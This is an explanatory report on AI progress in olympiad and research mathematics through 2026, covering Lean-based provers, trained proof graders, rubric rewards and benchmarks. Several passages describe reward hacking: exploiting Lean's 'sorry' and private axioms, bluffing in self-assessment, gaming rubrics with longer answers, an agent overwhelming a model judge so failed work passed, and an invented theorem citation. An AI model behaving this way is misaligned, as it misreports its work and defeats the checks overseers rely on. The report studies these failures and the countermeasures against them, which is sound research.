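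All this took a lot of computing power. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the main reinforcement learning took another 80,000. AlphaProof also trained for two to three days on variants of each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 olympiad.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. On 50 typical IMO problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time overall, 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. Such errors do little harm in practice problems, but a proof of the wrong statement earns no credit in a contest. Experts therefore translated the 2024 problems by hand.

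A model can also exploit the software around Lean. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a user leave a gap in a proof and fill it later. AlphaProof's training software also contained private axioms, and a system that could use them freely could prove any statement, including false ones. The researchers blocked steps that used "sorry". They also ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and checked that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

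*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a simpler reward of +1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, the model's success rate on its practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The full system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, within nine hours. Two other Lean systems solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

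Even ByteDance supplemented Lean with a language model's judgment. To handle long proofs, one of its models splits a theorem into lemmas, which are smaller claims for another model to prove later. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but this check can pass even if a lemma is false. A language model therefore tries to refute each lemma and then rates the whole plan. The model that proposed the plan gets a reward of +1 only if there are at least three lemmas, Lean accepts the structure and the rating is at least 0.7.

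ByteDance had earlier proved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with two formal systems, a Lean prover and a separate one for geometry (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). Harmonic's formal system also solved five. Solving five problems therefore did not require a way to reward hard-to-verify work. The LessWrong critic was right about this, whatever OpenAI did.

### Training a model to grade proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method for rewarding prose proofs in November 2025, four months after the medals. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from an olympiad website and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

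A grading model then learned to predict these scores without a reference solution. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematician's score and *s*′ was the grader's. It got 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if it was half a point off.

A grader can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore also had mathematicians score the grader's criticisms, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed just as accurate.

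The researchers found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The model submits a proof together with its own evaluation, and if the format is right, it receives

*R* = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its evaluation)

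The formula gives these rewards if the meta-verifier gives every honest evaluation full marks:

| Quality of the proof | The model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | at most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

Under this reward, a model that can't solve a problem scores higher by admitting it than by bluffing, but a correct proof still scores much higher than an admission of failure. OpenAI has not explained how its model learned to answer "No answer" on problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, but a reward like this one could teach a model to do that.

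As the proofs improved, people needed longer to find the remaining mistakes. The researchers therefore had the grader review each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. The researchers write that its scores agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

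For the hardest contest problems, the finished model starts by writing 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best student scored 90. The problems were already public, so contamination is possible, and DeepSeek chose the markers. The results are still strong evidence that a developer can train a model to write olympiad proofs without using Lean.

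This kind of reward takes more expert work and computation than matching an answer, since experts must first provide scores and a large model must then run many times. It also misses mistakes that both the grader and the meta-verifier overlook, and a model could learn to hide a gap in a step that looks routine. For example, model graders scored NVIDIA's incomplete proofs at the 2026 IMO too high.

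### Why grading matters more on harder problems

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and 300 are correct, the grader accepts 270 correct proofs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 340 accepted proofs, 79% are correct.

On a harder problem, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 proofs are correct. The same grader accepts 45 of those and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted proofs are correct. The grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before, but many more of the proofs are wrong. The table extends the example to a harder problem and a stricter grader.

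| Correct attempts | Accepted proofs that are correct, if 10% of wrong ones pass | Accepted proofs that are correct, if 1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

Training can work despite a surprising amount of grading error, because in this example a correct proof is still nine times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. However, the 10% error rate is an average. If the grader accepts one particular kind of false argument every time, that argument earns more reward on average than a correct proof, and training will make it more common.

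Checking each proof repeatedly helps if the errors are independent. If two such graders both had to accept a proof, the 32% would rise to 81%. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same gap. DeepSeek requires a proof to pass 64 checks, which also requires a grader that almost never rejects correct proofs. A grader that accepted a correct proof 90% of the time would accept it on all 64 checks only about once in 850 tries.

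Lean avoids this problem because it accepts almost no wrong proofs. Even if only one attempt in a million succeeds, a user can trust the one Lean accepts, provided the formal statement is right.

### Graded rewards outside mathematics

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, but developers can write rubrics for any of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining automatic rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

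Researchers at Meta applied the idea to writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. Another model wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the criteria, which the planner could not see. Access to the criteria made grading easier than planning, so a model could usefully grade a later version of itself.

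Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. Early in the project the plans became much longer, since a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and model graders tend to favour length. The researchers fixed this with a strict limit on the final plan's length. The experts' preference is encouraging for the general-ability view because no program can check a research plan. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging how promising they looked.

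A Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models. With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but the answers improved much less by the panel's judgment. At the start of the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. The rate of false acceptance therefore rose as the model learned what the grader would accept, whereas it stays fixed in the arithmetic above.

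The most common trick was to meet only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the strong grader, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the newly credited medical criteria, and this share did not grow.

However, a better grader did not fix flaws in the rubrics. The three panel models preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the judges were also models and that the link between the rubrics' design and the worse answers is only a correlation.

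This points to an advantage of mathematics that doesn't depend on Lean. Graders can use a rubric to check a proof for gaps, and one serious gap invalidates it, whatever else it contains. A doctor's advice has no such simple test, because it can include every recommended fact and still mislead the patient.

Models also exploit graders when they act as agents, using software to complete a task. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that one agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the model judge so that it passed failed work. An extra check on style stopped this. Developers can fix such flaws once they notice them, but to notice them they need a better judgement to compare with the grader's.

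### Whether checking is the bottleneck for AI research

A commenter on the August 2025 post in which Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timelines suggested that the methods behind the prose proofs might start to matter in 2026. Greenblatt asked why they should matter much for software agents. He thought the difficulty of checking their work was not the main thing holding those agents back, so a better way to reward hard-to-check work might not help them much.

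Another commenter disagreed, arguing that AI can improve most easily where checking is easy, so tasks with poor feedback are likely to be the bottleneck to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This might also explain why models did so much better on benchmarks than in people's daily work. Greenblatt mostly retracted his comment. But he still thought that software agents could become very good without much progress on harder-to-check tasks, and expected no noticeable jump when the olympiad methods reached ordinary products.

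Eight months later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice his earlier figure. One reason was that models could now do software projects that would take a person months or years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected models to handle such tasks at about four times the length of those in a standard test suite, but the ratio seemed to be about 20.

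Greenblatt explained that when work is easy to check, the developer can use the checks to reward the model in training, and the model can use them to find and fix its own mistakes while working. He thought the second benefit made the larger difference. Open problems have no known final answer to check against, so such answers are a limited kind of reward. Lean and a trained grader can still check work on open problems, though the grader makes errors at the rates described above. DeepSeek's most useful step may therefore have been teaching its model to check its own proofs.

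But most AI research is hard to check. Greenblatt wrote that it typically needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try and how to read the results, and that models' judgement was improving much more slowly than their other skills. When he tried to automate small safety projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. His experience supports both sides of the 2025 exchange, since work that was easy to check advanced even faster than he had expected, while work that was harder to check became the main constraint.

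The published systems settle part of the original dispute by showing that developers can reward prose proofs well enough to reach gold-medal level. The lack of an automatic check is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to expect AI to fail at a task. But DeepSeek started with mathematicians who could recognise a correct proof and agree on its score. Where experts can't do this, as with many business plans and research directions, nobody can supply the scores needed to train a grader, so success with proofs is little evidence that training would work there.

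## Whether the scores predicted success in mathematical research

When the 2025 medals were announced, Kevin Buzzard called it an open question whether machines would progress from school techniques to modern research. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called the idea of world-class AI mathematicians within a year a fantasy. But experts can agree on whether a research proof is correct, as they can with an olympiad proof, so developers had reason to hope the same training would work on research problems. Ten months after the medals, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture. By December 2026, AI had settled two of the Millennium problems and hundreds of less famous problems. These successes answer Buzzard's question, but judging how good AI has become at research mathematics also requires counting its failures.

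### Ten problems with unpublished answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten research questions whose solutions no model could have seen. The project's 11 founders drew the questions from their own work and posted them that February. They had never put the answers online, and they kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. After hearing from experts, the company thought that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It had also been confident in another proof that turned out to be wrong. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that OpenAI's researchers broke the project's rules by sometimes suggesting that the model retry strategies that looked promising. Scientific American's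 *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded at the time that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stricter second round. The organisers ran four systems themselves, so nobody could help a model during the test. Each system had 24 hours for ten new problems. Thirty experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The problems were hard for models of the time, since several leading ones had failed on all ten in preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes.

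Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five and the best system six or seven, depending on how a few borderline solutions are counted. The best system was a scaffold that let ChatGPT 5.5 Pro consult other companies' models when it got stuck. Running it on nine problems cost about $3,200, while running ChatGPT alone on all ten cost $117.

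Some of the work was original. On a problem about randomly driven equations, the best system found a proof quite different from the contributors' own, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. Other solutions relied heavily on existing work. Three systems solved a geometry problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his published proof of a similar result, and two of them reused his labels without citing his paper.

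All four systems failed to solve another geometry problem, by Larry Guth. ChatGPT derived the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. Nature reported that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. By October, GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten First Proof problems.

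### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

First Proof's contributors already knew the answers to their problems. During the same months, AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. A later Lean version of the disproof took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the shorter paper could cite, according to Epoch AI.

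In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture states that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor near every point, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge's three-dimensional example meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

An internal version of GPT-6 Astra then solved ten problems on which there had been no major progress for at least a decade. OpenAI published the solutions in August but, as Willison (2026) noted, did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

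The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its internal model had constructed a flow that breaks down. The flow is driven by an outside force, which the official problem statement allows. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) reports that a day earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result with Alpöge for fluids without friction, and had accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. The two announcements led to a dispute over credit. Still, *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling what had happened "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In November he and Alpöge posted a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

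On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them concerns the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that these zeros all have real part 1/2. Nobody had been able to prove any upper bound below 1 on their real parts, until OpenAI's model proved a bound of 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) points out that no human has read their proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

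On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by Claude. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal model found an operator with no such subspace, and proof checkers confirmed a formal version of the argument.

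Pagel used Wikipedia's list of famous mathematics problems to count the problems solved each year, whether by people or AI. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI. The 2026 count includes three problems that Wikipedia had not yet listed, but even without them, the total would be ten, more than three times the usual number.

### Who did what on Erdős's first problem

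Adamczewski and Bloom documented the solution to one of Erdős's problems well enough to separate the model's work from people's. Erdős posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The task is to choose *n* different positive whole numbers so that no two subsets have the same sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. Powers of two work, since the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the 16 different sums from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and is slightly better, because its largest number is 7 instead of 8.

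If the largest of the *n* numbers is *N*, the sums of their 2ⁿ subsets all lie between 0 and *nN*. These sums can all be different only if *nN* + 1 is at least 2ⁿ, so *N* can't be much less than 2ⁿ/*n*. Erdős and Leo Moser raised this lower bound to roughly 2ⁿ/√*n*. Erdős conjectured that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

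GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. It constructed a sequence of larger and larger matrices, or square arrays of numbers, whose determinants approach zero, and used them to build suitable sets. The proof does not show how large *n* must be to reach a given fraction, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably fix this.

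People chose the problem and had to make sense of the solution. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, selected it because it was interesting and difficult. The model worked without human guidance or internet access, but it had a library of Lean mathematics and 476,000 research papers from 2022 or earlier. It found the counterexample and wrote the formal proof, which a program checked. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. The model succeeded on two of its four attempts, at a cost of $405 and $1,384.

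The human and AI contributions to the Riemann proof are harder to separate. In such projects, according to Pagel, a mathematician frames the question and guides the work, while AI agents propose strategies, break the problem into smaller claims and try to prove them. Alpöge described repeated attempts of this kind with Claude. The Erdős solution is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is a much greater theorem.

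### How often AI failed

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%. By OpenAI's own account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 results, or about 4% of all the problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

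Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved Erdős's first conjecture, but this did not count towards its score because the model had gone over budget.

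Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the original run, the model solved five problems at least once. Epoch AI reports on the benchmark's website that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

| What counts as a success | Solved | Rate |
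|---|---|---|
| Any result in OpenAI's October release | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
| A full solution in OpenAI's October release | about 234 of about 4,000 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt by GPT-6 Astra for at most $300 | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, at least one success by GPT-6 Astra in all attempts | 5 of 68 | 7% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved by anyone by 29 October | 17 of 68 | 25% |

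The choice of problems explains part of the difference between 9% and 3%. Bloom picked what he considered the most interesting and difficult of 652 unsolved Erdős problems, while OpenAI chose its own 4,000. The rise from 3% to 25% was on the same 68 problems, so some of that rise must come from better models, more computation or human work.

OpenAI's October results came from the same unreleased model as its Navier–Stokes solution. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computation costs $100 to $1,000, so OpenAI may not have spent much more per solution than Epoch AI allowed. A better model may therefore matter more than a larger budget, although OpenAI used a different and probably much more expensive procedure for its zeta-function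 result.

Epoch AI also required every solution to be in Lean. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, especially if the argument depends on a theorem missing from Lean's library. More than half of OpenAI's results had no complete Lean proof at release. The 3% score may therefore considerably understate GPT-6 Astra's ability to find proofs, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge.

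Spending more solved more problems, but at a higher average cost. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions that counted, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per problem.

GPT-6 Astra also tended to succeed or fail consistently. It solved one problem on all six attempts and another on all four. It made a total of 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved. If its average chance of success on those attempts were 2%, it would fail all of them only about 3% of the time. A user with one hard problem would therefore probably gain little by running the same model a few more times.

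### High benchmark scores and open problems

Models that scored higher on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of short research problems with known answers, also did better on research proofs. But a high Tier 4 score did not mean a model could usually solve open problems.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | First Proof | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 4 or 5 of 10, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 0% |
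| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 7 of 10, on a later set | 3% |

The drop from 98% to 3% makes sense given how the problems were selected. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem had already solved it, while generations of mathematicians had failed to solve many of Bloom's problems.

A model that scores zero on the harder test may still be able to solve important open problems. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems, yet Alpöge had used the same model in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would score zero on 68 problems about one time in 16. With thousands of open problems to try, or an expert to choose a promising one, such a model could produce famous results even though it failed nearly every time.

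### What the announcements leave out

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled tests. He wrote that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computation they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. He named First Proof as an exception.

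Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to address these complaints. They also complained that nobody was systematically comparing different models on the same problems. The table compares their test with OpenAI's October release, which disclosed more than the company's earlier announcements.

| Missing information | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Results for all 68 problems | The approximate number of problems tried |
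| Cost | The limit for each attempt and the price of each solution | The average computation per result |
| Human help | None during an attempt, and the code is public | Prompts for ten results only |
| Overlap with the literature | No complete solution existed, but known methods may have been enough | No complete solution existed, but known methods may have been enough |
| Other models | Five models on the same problems | One unreleased model |

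Epoch AI's design fixes all of these problems except overlap with the literature, which it only partly fixes. A model can't copy the solution to an open problem, but it can combine two published methods that nobody had thought to combine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this may be perfectly good research, and even famous problems may need only a small change to an existing method. Experts may take months to decide how new a solution is.

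Another weakness of the benchmark is its cost accounting. GPT-6 Astra's price was about twice what Epoch AI had assumed, so attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true price. But the model had adjusted its work to a budget calculated at the wrong price, and might have worked differently with the correct one.

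### Which predictions of 2025 failed

Eric Schmidt predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and Marcus and Davis were wrong to call that a fantasy. Bloom had criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of those it solved were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques. But he considers the unit distance disproof and two other AI solutions a "watershed moment" for meaningful research. Schmidt may have been slightly too early, since the systems in June's First Proof test still fell short of top mathematicians, but he was much closer to being right than Marcus and Davis were.

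Buzzard asked, without making a forecast, whether models could go from school techniques to problems at the centre of modern research. They have, and they did so faster than most people expected.

Daniel Litt's caution holds up better. He named long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles to research by AI, though he allowed that some might soon be overcome. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. Solving hundreds of problems this way mostly doesn't involve long projects, so it doesn't show that a model can manage one. The Riemann proof took months, but Alpöge guided the work. Models may have learned to plan over months, but these results don't show it.

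The claim that models are unreliable at the frontier also held until at least June 2026, when First Proof's referees found invented theorems and missing citations. In *Math 2.0*, a talk given that October, Tao (2026) said that most frontier problems remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of computation. He also said that, increasingly often, a user needs no special expertise to get a solution to an open problem from AI.

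Ordinary mathematicians also changed how they worked. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may be because mathematicians became more willing to admit using AI. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he was saying leading models surpassed him on some tasks.

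Anyone who took the 2025 medals as a sign that AI would solve important research problems within a year or two was right, but using a FrontierMath score as the probability of solving the next open problem would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of 30.

### Posing questions and understanding answers

David Bessis argues that people outside mathematics mistake theorems for its main product. For one of his own favourite theorems, he writes, the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing the concepts that made it easy to express, rather than stating or proving it. One of his new definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture, and it was settling the conjecture that raised his standing among mathematicians. He calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite" of the version who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better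 mathematician.

On this view, AI could become superb at the prize-winning part of mathematics while doing little of the work that part depends on. Tao similarly argues that a solved problem used to be a good sign of progress in developing theories, training students and improving understanding, because these went together with solving problems. That may stop being true once companies optimise for solved problems alone. Tao wants people to check a proof, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and eventually rewrite it for textbooks, and he expects AI to produce proofs much faster than people can do all this. In the declaration Tao published in September, he and the other Fields medallists also wrote that the companies are harming mathematics by pursuing solutions as a benchmark.

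First Proof gives a small example of a correct proof produced with limited understanding. On a probability problem, the best system proved some cases that appear to be new, but it didn't identify its main tool as a version of a well-known conjecture. With that connection, it could have used an existing theorem to settle the problem for extremely small probabilities as well.

Proving major conjectures counted as research by the standards mathematicians used before AI could do it. Bloom included a problem in his benchmark only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bessis himself says that his profession gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and gives no credit for definitions. He may be right that this was always a mistake. But anyone who meant by "research" what journals and hiring committees meant was wrong to say in 2025 that AI was far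 from doing it.

Posing and solving problems also overlap more than the argument suggests. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A system that finds a long proof has to discover lemmas too, so it must already be able to pose some useful questions. But posing questions that serve a goal set by a person is easier than choosing the goal.

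Some AI proofs are comprehensible. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, one of the five problems it solved for Epoch AI, is short enough to outline here. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture states that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, where *k* is at most *n*.

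The proof goes through every possible order of the *n* points and, in each order, counts the points that share an edge with the first. If the graph has *m* edges, the total over all orders is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each edge counts once from each end and the other *n* − 1 points can come in any order. The main part of the proof is an induction showing that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if the graph lacks some tree with *k* points. Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a graph with more edges than this must contain every such tree. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, and a mathematician can learn from it as easily as from a human one.

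There is still little direct evidence about whether AI can choose worthwhile questions or create new theories. *Calabi-Yau at 50* observes that every result in its list of AI successes began with mathematicians who cared about the question. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions and developing understanding. The first observation describes how people have used AI so far, and the academy is forecasting its own members' work, so neither shows that models would fail if asked to choose the questions. First Proof's organisers consider conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but they wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing them.

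*From Solvers to Research* describes an experiment, suggested by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, that would come closer to testing research ability. A theorem prover would be given only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a claim about the size of certain whole numbers, without any outside theory or data. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using geometric ideas that other mathematicians had spent decades developing. To succeed without those ideas, a system would have to invent its own theory or find a new route to a proof.

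## Whether ability in mathematics carries over to other research

By late 2026 AI was proving major theorems, and the dispute over timelines had mostly shifted to whether it would soon do as well in other fields. People often confuse two claims here. One is that training a model on mathematics makes it better at other work, an effect called transfer. The other is that models good at mathematics are usually good at other things too. The second claim could be true without any transfer, because companies train their models on almost everything.

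How soon AI can do research in other fields depends partly on how well ability in mathematics transfers to them. If transfer is strong, a company could make a model better at biology by training it on more mathematics, and fields where work is hard to score automatically would benefit from training in fields where it is easy. If transfer is weak, every field needs its own practice problems and way of telling good work from bad, and some fields may wait years for them.

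### Training a model on nothing but mathematics

The cleanest way to test transfer is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. A larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer.

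| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
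| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies gained more than 20 points in mathematics. Outside mathematics, the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests, while the copy trained by imitation got worse on six of them. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models from other developers. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields, but they consistently carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

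The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating another model's writing. They measured how far each copy's internal representations had moved from the original's. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two copies had shifted almost equally, by 36.9 and 38.2, on the last four tests in the table, where the imitating copy lost the most.

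Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning copy, this gives about 80% on the other reasoning tests and 29% on the remaining ones. These figures make transfer look stronger than it was, because they depend heavily on ACPBench and CoQA, where the original model scored only about 10%. A model fresh from pretraining can fail a test simply by not answering in the expected form. Many kinds of further training would correct that, and the imitating copy gained even more on ACPBench. Without these two tests, the figures fall to about 15% and 5%.

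The remaining transfer is real but uneven. The copy trained by reinforcement learning gained 15 points on science questions and 11 on programming, but less than 3 on medical questions and less than 1 on following instructions. The gains were largest in the fields most like mathematics, which roughly fits the narrow-domain view. But the strictest version of that view is wrong, because mathematics training did help in other fields.

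### Whether the training adds anything new

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning does even within mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The original models sometimes generated the same lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

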